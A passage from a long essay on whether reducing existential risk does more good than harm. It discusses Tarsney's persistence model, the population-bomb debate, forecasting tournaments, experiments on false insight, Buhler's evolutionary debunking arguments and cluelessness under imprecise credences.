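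where p is the increase in the probability of survival, t is the number of years since the far future began, and v(t) is how much better the world is each year with a civilization than without one.

The result depends on whether people settle space. If they do, v(t) grows roughly with the cube of time, as the settled volume does, and the integral is proportional to 1/r⁴, so halving r makes the intervention 16 times as valuable. If people stay on Earth and v(t) is constant, the integral is proportional to 1/r, and halving r only doubles the value.

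Tarsney assumes that spending $1 million on preventing catastrophe raises humanity's chance of survival by two in a hundred trillion. With space settlement, this spending is better than spending on public health if events that would cancel its effect happen less than about once every 7,400 years (an annual rate, r, below about 0.000135). If civilization stays on Earth and produces ten billion years of good life each year, such events must happen less than once every 50 million years for the same to be true.

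Nobody knows r, the rate at which later events would cancel an intervention's effect. Averaging over its possible values favours trying to influence the long term, because a small chance that the influence lasts extremely long can outweigh everything else. Tarsney therefore concludes that the case for doing so looks robust for people willing to act on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, but may be weak for others.

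Tarsney's model cannot show whether reducing existential risk does more good than harm, because he assumes the answer. He considers only goals that seem better in expectation than the alternative, and he sets aside the effects of a future civilization on Earth's animals. If v(t) were negative throughout, the formula would give a harm that fades at the same rate as the benefit would have.

If v(t) changes sign, however, the rate of fading can determine whether the integral is positive or negative. Suppose a surviving civilization is worth +1 a year for its first 10,000 years, and −1 a year after that because value selection has changed what people want. If r is 0.000135, most of the influence has faded before the value turns negative, and the integral is about +3,600. If r is 0.00001, it is about −81,000. If the two rates are equally likely, the average is about −39,000, because the slower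 rate produces a much larger total. The sign therefore depends most on the futures in which today's actions matter longest, which are also the futures that people know least about.

### The population debate

People have already changed their minds on a similar question, whether more births would do more good than harm. In the late 1960s many scientists and governments thought the world had too many births, and many now worry that it has too few.

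The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was lost. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes. World population was then about 3.5 billion and growing by about 2% a year, fast enough to double in 35 years.

Governments and international agencies expanded the family planning programs they were already funding. Some governments used force. India carried out more than eight million sterilizations in 1976–77, many under pressure from officials, and China began limiting most couples to one child around 1980. Meanwhile, plant breeders and farmers greatly increased harvests of wheat and rice.

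The starvation that Ehrlich predicted did not happen. Famines killed people in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia during the 1970s, but far fewer than he had predicted. The population has since passed eight billion, and the average person has more food than in 1968. Ehrlich couldn't claim that his warning had prevented the disaster, because he had said that no programme could prevent it, and because the new wheat had reached India before his book came out.

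The outcome did not disprove other parts of his argument. Eight billion people may still be doing lasting damage to the climate or to other species. The outcome also does not show what would have happened without family planning, although China's birth rate had already halved during the 1970s, before the one-child policy.

A famous bet between Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon settled even less. In 1980 Simon, who thought that more people meant more good ideas, bet that five metals would become cheaper, after inflation, over the next ten years. They did, and Ehrlich paid. But economists who later repeated the calculation for other ten-year periods since 1900 found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. The bet had a precise question and a fixed end date, which no one has for whether reducing existential risk does more good than harm, yet its result still depended largely on the starting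 year.

Demographers did rather well. Muehlhauser lists a 1980 forecast that world population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was a little under 6.2 billion, so the forecast was about 3% too high after twenty years. The mistake was in predicting how the extra people would affect everyone else, which depended on farming, technology and politics as well as births.

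Many people now worry instead that births are falling and the population may shrink. China now encourages couples to have up to three children. This worry may be better founded than Ehrlich's, but it also depends on projecting a trend far ahead and assuming that people won't adapt. Half a century was long enough to refute a prediction with a specific date, but not to settle whether population growth was good on balance. During that time, governments that acted on a confident answer greatly harmed people who had no say in it.

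### Experts who did not persuade each other

When evidence can't settle a question, discussion might still bring informed people closer to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. The institute recruited 80 experts, most of whom studied particular risks, and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on short-term questions. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and could earn rewards for accuracy and persuasive arguments.

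The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The gap was proportionally wider for extinction caused by AI, with medians of 3% and 0.38%. After months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much.

In 2025 the institute checked the questions that had come due and found that the superforecasters and the experts had been about equally accurate. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. On average, the superforecasters had put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts had put it at 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. But across the whole set of questions, the more accurate forecasters did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of extinction risk. The short-term results therefore gave outsiders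 no good reason to prefer either group's long-term view.

These forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT, and participants may think differently now. Their failure to converge is still instructive, because their question was much easier than whether reducing existential risk does more good than harm. They agreed on what extinction meant and didn't have to say whether it would be good or bad.

### A week of voting

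The EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) came closer to addressing whether reducing existential risk does more good than harm. The Forum is a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. From 17 to 23 March 2025, users voted on whether the next person or donor would do more good by reducing the chance of extinction or by improving the futures in which humanity survives. According to the Forum's announcement, users would place their avatars on a banner running from strong disagreement to strong agreement and explain their positions in comments.

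Votes described in the Forum's *Discussion Thread* ranged from fairly strong agreement to one step short of complete disagreement. The reasons are more informative than the positions, because people with quite different views of the sign could vote the same way:

| Voter's reason | Priority it supports | What it implies about the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows how to steer the far future | Preventing extinction | Little, though most who gave this reason seemed to think it positive |
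| On its present course, the future is bad on average | Improving the future | Negative |
| Only suffering matters, so extinction is not bad in itself | Improving the future | Neutral or negative |
| Preventing extinction benefits people alive today, but creating new people has no value in itself | Improving the future | Positive, but on a modest scale |
| Most AI catastrophes would leave some intelligent life | Improving the future | Nothing |

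Some voters expressed doubt about whether reducing existential risk does more good than harm. One wrote, "I genuinely have no idea." Another thought the value of survival was positive "but not robustly so", because theory favoured it while history was ambiguous. A third thought that reducing existential risk was probably harmful, because a future run by humans or AI could contain vastly more suffering than the present world. This voter was unsure whether anyone could improve that future, and acknowledged a bias from having joined effective altruism mainly because of an organization that works on reducing suffering.

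A reader asked the voter who expected a bad future why they didn't work to increase the risk of extinction. The voter answered that this would be hard without breaking good rules, such as not lying and not killing people. Someone else added that a person with this view could still argue openly against work to prevent extinction.

Much of the discussion was about what the statement meant. The organizers had defined "our" extinction as the end of intelligent life that began on Earth, so an AI that killed everyone and carried on by itself might count as survival. One voter ignored the definition for that reason. An organizer admitted that the same problem had come up in the symposium with MacAskill, and proposed counting such an AI as survival only if it was conscious or otherwise mattered morally. A voter objected that people with different moral views would then disagree about what counted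 as extinction. Another participant, citing MacAskill, described the choice as between two kinds of existential risk, dying out and surviving under bad values.

jackva, another Forum user, objected to holding the debate at all. Few projects clearly do one of these things and not the other, so settling the question would change little, while debating it in public could alienate potential allies. This is a fair criticism of the choice between priorities. It has less force against asking about the sign, since a convincing negative answer would be a reason to stop some projects altogether.

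### What agreement is worth

In Tetlock and colleagues' data, the average forecast was more accurate than most of the individual forecasters who contributed to it, and averaging helped most for forecasts 25 years ahead. Averaging cancels random errors, where one person guesses too high and another too low, but it doesn't correct an error that everyone shares.

If n people's errors have the same typical size and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

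n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.3, a hundred people are worth about 3.3 independent ones, and no crowd of any size can be worth more than 1/0.3. Effective altruists who judge the sign have often read the same few authors and discussed them with each other. On the Forum's banner, they could also see where others had placed themselves. Nobody has measured the correlation between their errors, but it is unlikely to be small.

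Selection can produce a consensus without any persuasion. Suppose people who think seriously about the far future are evenly split on whether humanity's survival is good, and those who think it is good are four times as likely to join a community devoted to protecting it. Then 80% of the members will think survival is good, even if none has ever changed their mind. A group devoted to preventing suffering could end up with the opposite majority in the same way. The persuasion tournament's experts had probably been selected similarly, since people who think a risk is negligible seldom make a career of studying it.

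When such groups disagree, at least one group's consensus is not a reliable guide, though the truth need not lie halfway between them. The groups may disagree because they weigh suffering differently, rather than because someone is wrong about the facts.

A better survey would ask separately how much happiness and suffering people expect, how they weigh one against the other, and what they think would follow extinction. It would include people who have never belonged to either community and collect answers before respondents had seen anyone else's. Agreement on the forecasts among people who weigh suffering differently would then be stronger evidence than a large majority on the Forum. But if they all relied on the same mistaken intuition about the far future, the survey wouldn't reveal it.

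## Experiments on false insight, and where convictions about the far future come from

Many people can make the same mistake and each feel that they have discovered something. Someone who first reads about world selection may suddenly conclude that preventing a war could save mostly bad futures, and feel sure of it before checking the premises. Psychologists call it an insight, or an "Aha" moment, when an idea comes suddenly, with pleasure and a strong sense of being right. A false insight is one in which a person feels they have discovered how something works but is mistaken.

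Psychologists can count false insights because their puzzles have known answers. We don't have known answers about the far future, so the experiments can't show how often insights about it are right. They can show what makes a feeling of insight trustworthy in a puzzle, and we can then ask whether the same conditions hold for insights about the value of humanity's survival.

### How often insights are right

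The evidence begins well for insight. Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016), in *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, ran four experiments with different kinds of puzzle. In one kind, people saw three words, such as "crab", "pine" and "sauce", and had to find a fourth that forms a compound with each of them ("apple"). In another, they had to recognize an object in a scrambled picture. They had 15 or 16 seconds per puzzle, and after each answer they reported whether it had come by insight or by step-by-step analysis. Otto, in *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right*, an article from Drexel University, gives the results for the purely verbal and purely visual puzzles. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* reports a later comparison, with more than 400 people, on three tasks:

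| Puzzles | Insight answers correct | Analytic answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal (Salvi and colleagues) | 94% | 78% |
| Visual (Salvi and colleagues) | 78% | 42% |
| Compound words (later comparison) | 63% | 38% |
| TriBond (later comparison) | 38% | 19% |
| LocBond (later comparison) | 63% | 34% |

In each row, the odds of being right were between 2.6 and 4.9 times as high for insight answers as for analytic ones. The review *Gestalt's Perspective on Insight* also reports this advantage for anagrams, picture riddles and magic tricks. But insights can be right more often than analytic answers to the same puzzles and still be mostly wrong. On the TriBond puzzles, 62% of insights were wrong.

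Salvi and colleagues think that insights are correct more often than answers reached by analysis because the unconscious work behind an insight either finishes or produces nothing, whereas someone reasoning consciously can stop halfway and guess. The timing of the errors fits this explanation. In the last five seconds before the deadline, 34% of answers to the verbal puzzles were wrong, compared with 10% of earlier answers, and most of the late errors came from people who said they were using analysis. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the pressure to guess before a deadline, which a philosopher who spends five years on an argument about the far future doesn't face.

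People also decided for themselves which answers to call insights, and they may have used the label for answers they were already sure of. In *Mind wandering "Ahas" versus mindful reasoning*, experimenters told 66 people which approach to use. The participants found the insight approach more natural and thought it more effective, but they got half the puzzles right with either one.

Famous discoveries make insight seem more reliable than it is because, as Salvi says in Otto's article, people tend to report the insights that worked and neglect the rest. The mathematician Yitang Zhang recalled knowing immediately that his idea about prime numbers would work, and after months of work he proved it. Mathematicians who felt the same certainty about a bad idea found out when they tried to prove it. Someone with a new idea about the next million years can also spend months on it, but can't test it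 with a proof.

### Making people feel they have solved it

False insights occur even when experimenters don't try to cause them. Danek and Wiley (2017), in *What about False Insights?*, asked 70 people to work out how a magician had done 37 tricks, and some of the wrong explanations came with an Aha experience. To study such errors properly, psychologists needed a way to cause them.

In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* (2022), Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues gave 150 psychology students lists of ten related words to memorize, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", followed by four anagrams. The solution to one anagram was "endanger", but the experimenters had arranged its letters to look like "gardener", which differs by one letter and fits the list. Students had a false insight on 37% of these misleading anagrams and on 7% to 9% of the others.

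The experimenters used two sets of word lists, and their published figures let us estimate how often an Aha on a trap was right. In one set, students solved 27% of the traps and had false insights on 35%, so even if every correct solution came with an Aha, only 44% of the insights were right (27 out of 62). In the other set, they solved 4% and had false insights on 39%, so at most 9% were right. On Salvi and colleagues' verbal puzzles, the same feeling went with 94% accuracy. The students could not tell from the feeling which kind of puzzle they were facing.

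A second experiment, with 150 people recruited online, separated the two parts of the trap. Some participants saw unrelated words beforehand, and some saw the letters in random order:

| | Letters arranged to mislead | Letters in random order |
|---|---|---|
| Related words beforehand | 24% | 12% |
| Unrelated words beforehand | 7% | 9% |

The figures are the share of trap anagrams that produced a false insight. Neither part had much effect alone. People needed to have an idea in mind already and then see something that looked like an instance of it.

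Arguments about the far future can meet both conditions. After a week of reading about considerations that reverse the case for reducing existential risk, a person has such reversals in mind and will soon come across a fact that resembles one. The resulting argument would feel like a discovery whether it was right or wrong. It may still be right, since people also need preparation to notice real discoveries.

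The strength of the feeling is little help in telling true insights from false ones. On a ten-point scale, participants rated their false insights 5.8 and their true ones 6.1 in the first experiment, and 5.4 and 6.1 in the second. If single insights varied as much as participants' averages did, a true insight would feel stronger than a false one about 55% of the time in the first experiment and 59% in the second, compared with 50% by chance.

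Knowing about the danger hardly protects people either. In *The illusion of insight* (2023), 255 people attempted the same kind of task, some after a warning. A simple warning made no difference, but a detailed explanation of the trick reduced false insights slightly. Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) found in *Thinking style and psychosis proneness do not predict false insights* that neither trait predicted who would have them, so the problem doesn't seem to be confined to careless or unusual minds.

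Grimmer and colleagues conclude that an insight signals how well a new idea fits what a person already believes. If those beliefs are wrong, the insight will be wrong too. In the anagram task, the experimenters planted the misleading belief a minute earlier. For the far future, we would have to ask where people's background beliefs came from, which Buhler's arguments address.

### When the feeling attaches to something else

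An insight can also make an unrelated claim seem true. In an experiment that Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) reported in *The dark side of Eureka*, 300 people read statements that each had one scrambled word. For example, "Indonesia" was scrambled in the false claim that the Cocos Islands are part of Indonesia. Warren (2019) describes the procedure in *Eureka moments have a "dark side"*. Participants saw 26 statements, half of them false, and had 20 seconds to unscramble each word before learning the answer. They solved about 60% and reported an Aha moment on 39% of trials. They rated statements as truer when they had solved the anagram, and truer still when the solution came with an Aha moment, whether or not the statement was true.

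Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, repeated the experiment with 15 claims that nobody can prove, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion". These are closer than factual claims to beliefs about whether humanity's future is worth having. On a scale from 1 to 12, people rated a claim 7.2 on average when its anagram gave them an Aha and 6.4 when it didn't. The researchers recruited 3,000 people and kept half for a replication, in which the figures were 7.3 and 6.5.

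Nobody can assign Aha moments at random, so the link between them and higher ratings may arise because people who already believed a claim found its last word easier to guess. The researchers did randomly decide who saw anagrams, and those who saw them gave higher ratings. But the researchers excluded anyone who had solved no anagrams or felt no Aha, which left 443 people in the anagram group and 807 in the other. A further experiment with 1,564 people used hints to keep the groups more even. Some participants solved the anagram first and waited ten seconds before they saw the claim. With no wait, an Aha went with a rating 0.9 points higher. After the wait, the difference was 0.2 points and could easily have been chance. However, among correctly solved anagrams alone, the researchers couldn't show that the wait had changed the effect.

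Laukkonen suggests, in PsyPost's *New psychology research shows that aha moments can increase the perceived veracity*, that the feeling of insight evolved to help people choose between ideas quickly, because nobody could get through a conversation while carefully analyzing every thought. The need for speed is a good reason to rely on insight in a casual argument, but not when judging existential risk, because that judgment can wait a few months.

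These experiments slightly changed how people rated claims they had no stake in, and nobody gave up a worldview. But a long argument, such as one of Bostrom's deliberation ladders, gives people a small insight each time they see how a step follows. If some of the feeling of insight carries over to the conclusion, a clever argument will seem truer than a dull one with equally good premises. Nobody has tested this with arguments about the far future, although the experiment would be easy to run.

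The ten-second wait removed a feeling that had come from somewhere else. This doesn't mean that a short wait corrects false insights, since someone who has misread "endanger" as "gardener" will probably still misread it ten seconds later.

### Explaining how it works

People can also overrate their understanding without a sudden feeling of insight. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked students at Yale to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The students then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, and rated themselves again, this time lower. Many had mistaken familiarity with a lock for knowledge of what happens inside it. Ratings fell much less for other kinds of knowledge, such as the capitals of countries or the plots of films, so the students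 weren't just becoming more modest about everything.

Trying to write out an explanation can correct a false sense of understanding, including about humanity's future. For example, "Competition will select for ruthless values, so survival will do more harm than good" sounds like an explanation, but writing it out in full shows that it needs several further premises, including two that no writer who modelled the process asserts.

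Still, writing out the steps of an explanation exposes missing steps better than wrong ones. A student who forgets the springs when explaining a lock will notice that nothing makes the pins move. But a writer who doesn't know how digital minds would feel can fill the gap with a plausible guess, and nothing will show if it's wrong.

People may also lose confidence in their understanding without changing their opinion. In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people rated their understanding of political policies lower, and took more moderate positions, after trying to explain how policies such as a cap-and-trade scheme for carbon emissions would work. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the work in 2021, people again rated their understanding lower, but their positions did not become more moderate. Someone who finds they can't explain why the future will be good, or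 bad, may well still believe that it will be.

### No training for the far future

Buhler asks where such persistent beliefs come from. In *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, Buhler addresses longtermists, who try to have a good overall effect on the long-term future. He argues as follows:

1. People's beliefs about which actions improve the long-term future depend decisively on judgment calls.
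2. Evolution has never worked, even indirectly, against people who get those judgment calls wrong.
3. So nobody is justified in holding a view, other than an agnostic one, about which actions longtermism recommends.

To support the first premise, he lists 15 things that anyone assessing existential risk reduction would have to take into account. They include how wild animals fare, whether people will spread wildlife to other planets, whether civilizations would trade or fight, what to make of considerations nobody has thought of, and, last on the list, how to weigh all the others.

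OscarD, a commenter, suggested some milder actions might avoid the problem, such as encouraging very altruistic people to study moral questions. Buhler asked him to imagine Alice, who is as able and well informed as he is and agrees with him about every relevant factor, but thinks this would do slightly more harm than good. If OscarD is 53% confident that it helps and Alice is 45% confident, they differ only in their judgment calls, and Buhler sees no reason to trust either figure more than one from a "dart-throwing chimp".

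OscarD replied that reasonable people also disagreed about who would win the 2024 American presidential election, and nobody concludes that election forecasts are worthless. Buhler accepts that those forecasts involve judgment calls, but thinks the second premise fails for them. Some people demonstrably forecast elections well, and sensing which way a group is leaning presumably helped our ancestors survive.

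Buhler also considers objections to the second premise. One is that people who can shape the distant future will have more influence on it, so evolution should favour them. He answers that evolution would favour influence whether it was good or bad. Another is that good judgment about the far future could be a by-product of abilities that evolution did select, which he thinks would be a lucky coincidence. He also considers why people would have intuitions about the far future at all if these don't track the truth. He points out that people used to picture aliens as small green creatures, and nobody supposes that evolution selected for accurate beliefs about aliens. A last objection is that the argument undermines itself, since anyone who accepts it is also relying on an evolved brain. But accepting it takes only basic logic, and ancestors who couldn't reason at that level were less likely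 to survive.

Michael St. Jules pointed out that the conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises alone. The argument also assumes that only evolution could have weeded out bad judgment calls, and that a belief is justified only if some past pressure worked against mistakes about that subject, or about subjects similar enough for the skill to carry over. Some philosophers reject the second assumption and hold that how things seem to a person can itself justify a belief. Buhler conceded both points. He allowed that someone might credit God with our ability to judge, and said he had taken for granted that a justified belief has to track the truth better than chance.

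The first gap is more serious than Buhler's answer suggests, even without appealing to God. Evolution never selected people for reading satellite images, but meteorologists forecast tomorrow's rain well because they find out every day whether they were right. People can acquire good judgment through practice with feedback, as Kahneman and Klein described. The second premise therefore has to be that no process, including evolution and learning, has corrected people's judgments about what is good for the far future.

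That broader premise is plausible for the final weighing, which nobody has had a chance to practise. It is less plausible for some of the separate estimates, because engineers know something about what machines can do and historians know something about how institutions decay. The argument also applies equally to optimists and pessimists.

### Optimism and the pressure to reproduce

Buhler's other argument, in *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls* (2025), is aimed at optimists who believe that reducing existential risk and making humanity's future bigger are good in the long run. If judgment calls decide the matter, he says, we should ask whether they come from a process that tends to produce correct ones or from evolutionary pressure towards pro-natalist beliefs, which favour having children and enlarging the population. Ancestors who felt that humanity's future was bright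 may have tried harder to survive and had more children, whether or not they were right.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument, which tries to weaken a belief by explaining it by causes unrelated to its truth. Such arguments often commit a fallacy, since a belief with a disreputable origin can still be supported by good reasons. Buhler thinks his argument avoids this fallacy because the reasons given on each side have not settled the question. He quotes the philosopher Guy Kahane, who says that a belief's origin matters most "when reasons have run out".

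He calls the argument valid but not necessarily strong. He also says that it does not by itself support pessimism, since a reason to doubt a belief is not a reason to believe the opposite.

If 80% of people would feel optimistic given a good future for humanity, and 40% given a bad one, then feeling optimistic should move someone from even odds to two to one in favour of a good future. But if evolution would make 80% of people optimistic in either case, optimism is not evidence and the odds stay even. Debunking optimism in this way removes it as evidence and leaves the person with whatever other grounds they had.

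A pessimistic feeling about the future might still be some evidence. Suppose selection has pushed most people towards optimism but left them somewhat sensitive to the truth, so that 90% would feel optimistic if the future were good and 80% if it were bad. Pessimism would then favour a bad future by two to one, because 20% of people would feel it if the future were bad and only 10% if it were good. Optimism would favour a good future by only nine to eight. But this works only if nothing else makes people pessimistic, and low mood or a few years among people who study suffering might easily do so.

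### Was optimism selected?

Buhler called it "trivially true" that some selection of this kind exists and thought the real question was how strong it is. A commenter he addresses as Cody disagreed. Natural selection can act on a belief only if children inherit it, and nobody has shown that optimism about humanity's distant future is heritable or that it spread among our ancestors for this reason. Cody thought it more likely that evolution had selected for wanting sex and caring for children, which produce offspring whether or not people have any opinion about the distant future. By comparison, evolutionary biologists have studied kinship in many species, so a debunking explanation of our special concern for relatives has some research to support it.

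Stories of this kind are also too easy to invent. Pessimists might have noticed dangers that optimists missed, and agnostics might have saved energy by not thinking about the distant future at all. Cody also suggested that pessimism about the far future could have led people to concentrate on their own families. Buhler replied that pessimists of the relevant kind do care about the far future and want it to be smaller, which would do little to help anyone reproduce. That reply answers only the last story, and since all of these stories are about equally well supported, none gives much reason to distrust one side in particular.

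Many people also feel that creating a happy person is neutral. If evolution had made us favour larger populations, we should expect most people to find it obviously good. In Cody's experience, philosophers treat neutrality as the intuitive view, which arguments for longtermism have to overcome. Buhler answered that most people with that intuition have no view about the far future, so they aren't relevant to his question, which is why the people who do have a view are mostly optimists.

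Buhler's answer is a better defence of asking the question than of his own explanation. If evolution favoured pro-natal feelings, it did so in everyone's ancestors, so people who have never heard of longtermism should have those feelings too. If only a small community is optimistic, how it recruits members would be a simpler explanation. The research on families doesn't help Buhler much either. Parents' and children's family sizes are only weakly linked, and wanting children of one's own is very different from holding a belief about the value of civilization.

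For better evidence, researchers could ask twins how good they expect humanity's distant future to be, and compare identical with fraternal pairs to see whether the belief is heritable. They could also ask older people the same question and record how many children they've had. If optimists had no more children than pessimists with similar incomes and religious beliefs, Buhler's explanation would lose most of its appeal, though people today live so differently from our ancestors that the result wouldn't refute it.

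### Does this undermine every belief?

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objected to the whole approach. He argued that if justified beliefs could not rest on judgment calls, we couldn't even be justified in believing in an external world. In his view, everyone has to start from something that reasoning did not establish, so we should use our judgment as well as we can. He counts "it would be bad if everyone died" as an example of good judgment.

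Chappell also rejects the idea that evolution is an unreliable source merely because it selects for survival and not truth. Evolution disposes us to believe that pain is bad, and that belief is true. If having more people is good, evolutionary pressure to think so is equally harmless. Buhler suggested that someone who favours larger populations purely because the belief helped her ancestors to reproduce would be right only by luck. Chappell replied that every philosophical belief has a cause other than its truth, because philosophical truths don't cause anything. In his view, debunking gives people a reason to re-examine their starting points, but they may keep them if they still seem right. He accepts that this leaves an element of luck, since two people can each be coherent and confident while only one has good starting points, and they have no neutral test to find out which.

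Buhler objected that he had only said we should ask whether these judgment calls are reliable, not that judgment calls can't justify anything. Chappell's reply is persuasive about basic values. If someone holds that suffering counts for more than happiness, we can't tell from the history of the human brain whether they are right.

But judgments about whether humanity's survival does more good than harm also contain forecasts, and whether people in ten thousand years will run farms full of suffering minds is a factual question. If we learned that someone would have expected a kind future whatever the evidence was, we should discount that expectation as we would the reading of a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees. Buhler notes that optimists and pessimists may disagree only about the facts. Where they do, it is fair to ask where their expectations come from, though the answer so far is mostly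 speculation.

Another commenter questioned Chappell's example, arguing that if small animals count, most of the individuals on Earth die prematurely every few weeks, often painfully, so early death on a vast scale is already normal. The commenter said that extinction differs because no future people would exist, and that it is less strange to be unsure whether that would be bad. Chappell agreed that the absence of future people was a very important part of what he meant. The distinction affects what the intuition is evidence of. People have plenty of experience of death and grief, so their horror at everyone dying is a good guide to how bad it would be for those alive at the time, but it may be no evidence at all about what the next billion years would contain.

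### Checks for someone who thinks they have found one

Warnings had very little effect in the experiments. This suggests that someone who becomes convinced that a new consideration reverses the case for reducing existential risk needs to do more than try to be careful, and should check the idea using procedures that don't depend on how it feels.

The easiest way for people to check a conviction about the far future is to wait. They could write down the conclusion and their confidence in it, then judge it again a month later from a bare list of premises, without the examples that made it exciting. This should remove excitement that came from something other than the strength of the argument, such as the pleasure of following a clever proof. It won't correct a misreading, so they should also write out each step from the action to its effect on the value of the future, and mark the steps they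 can't explain.

They could test whether their reading had prepared them to see a reversal by giving the premises, without the conclusion, to people who have read nothing on the subject and asking which conclusion the premises support. They could also write a mirror image of the argument. On world selection, for example, people have argued both that the worlds most in danger have worse futures than average and that they have better ones. Half the readers would see one version and half the other. If both halves are equally convinced, their conviction is no evidence about which version is right.

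Someone who dismisses other people's optimism as an evolved bias should spend ten minutes trying to invent an equally good story that explains their own pessimism as a bias. If they succeed, they should discount both views or neither.

They could also measure how easily they are convinced. Medicine has many surprising arguments that a standard treatment does more harm than good, and clinical trials have confirmed some and refuted others. Someone could collect 20 of each, have a colleague remove the names and outcomes, and judge them all. Accepting 16 of the confirmed arguments and 4 of the refuted ones would match the 80% and 20% acceptance rates used in the opening false-alarm calculation, which put the chance that a convincing reversal is real at about 17%. The true figure for arguments about the far future would probably be lower, because doctors have seen many treatments fail and learned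 what such failures look like.

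## Whether a belief about the sign can be justified without a test

A person could wait a month, write out every step of their argument, ask strangers to judge the premises, and still be convinced that reducing existential risk does more good than harm, or the reverse. These checks catch some mistakes, but none of them tests the belief against what happens in the far future. Some philosophers think careful judgment can justify a view without such a test, while others think we should suspend judgment.

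### Two kinds of cluelessness

In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that nobody can know most of the consequences of their actions. If a driver brakes for a cat, the cars behind get home a little later, some couples conceive at different moments, and different children are born. One of their descendants might become a dictator or cure a disease.

Hilary Greaves replied in "Cluelessness" (2016) that this kind of ignorance, which she calls simple cluelessness, is mostly harmless. The driver has no more reason to think that braking will lead to a dictator than that driving on will. The unknown effects are symmetrical as far as anyone can tell, so the driver can ignore them and decide based on what will happen to the cat.

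Complex cluelessness is harder to escape. It arises when people have specific reasons to expect good effects and other specific reasons to expect bad ones, but can't tell which are weightier. Greaves's example is a charity that saves children's lives. Its work may change population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would help and that it would do harm. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out.

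Reducing extinction risk raises the same difficulty. Happy descendants, miserable digital workers and the aliens who might replace us are specific considerations, each with its own evidence and gaps. Not knowing how to add them up doesn't justify assuming that they cancel out.

### When a range gives no verdict

An imprecise credence is a degree of belief represented by a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose that survival is worth +1 if humanity's future would be good and −1 if it would be bad, and that extinction is worth 0. If p is the probability of a good future, then

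expected value of survival = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

For someone whose credence ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, the expected value ranges from −0.2 to +0.2. Survival is better than extinction at one end of the range and worse at the other, so the calculation doesn't show which is better.

This person is not indifferent. Someone with a credence of exactly 0.5 would be indifferent, and an extra benefit of 0.05 would make them prefer survival. With the wider range of credences, the same benefit only shifts the expected value to between −0.15 and +0.25, so there is still no verdict. In the model from *Axiological Cluelessness*, even the benefit of saving everyone alive today would not settle the question for someone whose credence in good futures ranged from 49% to 51%.

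Maximality, the usual rule for choosing with imprecise credences, is to prefer one action to another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability in the range. Mogensen discusses the rule in "Maximal Cluelessness" (2021) and, according to Buhler's *A list of resources on Cluelessness* (2025), finds it plausible although it might never recommend anything.

Critics object that the ends of a range of probabilities are as hard to justify as a single number. Anthony DiGiovanni argues in *Should you go with your best guess?* that the arguments for always having definite beliefs are weak. He considers a range the least bad way to represent a vague state of mind, and sees no point in replacing it with something even more arbitrary. Still, moving the lower end from 0.49 to 0.51 would turn "no verdict" into a clear preference for survival, so a person's answer can depend on an arbitrary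 choice of boundary.

### The unawareness argument

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that unawareness, the failure to conceive of some possibilities that matter, leaves people without any guidance from impartial altruism:

1. To justify preferring one action to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealized version of ourselves, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value. It is not enough that the action follows a good rule of thumb.
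2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no grounds for expecting our idealized selves to rank either action higher, or to rank them equal. We should not force ourselves to produce an exact number or a best guess.
3. Because of unawareness, our understanding of any two actions' total consequences is that coarse.

He concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds. People can still have reasons to be honest and compassionate, so this doesn't imply that nothing matters.

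DiGiovanni defends the third premise in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025). Even the possibilities that people have thought of are vague. "Benevolent humans settle space" covers an enormous variety of worlds and has no single obvious value. Dividing it into more precise cases soon becomes unmanageable, because each yes-or-no question doubles the number of cases. Twenty questions produce about a million cases, and each would need a probability and a value.

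The sign may also depend on possibilities that nobody has thought of. Suppose someone knows six reasons to think survival is good and four to think it is bad. If they found these without bias, the undiscovered reasons probably lean the same way. But if they were twice as likely to notice a reason for optimism as one for pessimism, the full set contains about three favourable reasons for every four unfavourable ones. A bias of only 1.5 to 1 would remove the favourable majority. DiGiovanni thinks that people's interests, reading and social circles affect which ideas occur to them, and that nobody can say how strongly or in which direction.

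He also says a project can fail because its goal is bad or because it doesn't advance its goal. In the formula Δp × (S − E), the first is a mistake about S − E and the second is a mistake about Δp. His example of the second is research on controlling untrustworthy AI systems. He guesses that this research could change the probability of a future ruled by rogue AI by anywhere from −2 to +1 percentage points. The probability could rise because the research might make AI companies complacent. He says the numbers are made up, and that this is his point, since nobody has grounds for a narrower range.

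### Two conditions for trusting an intuition

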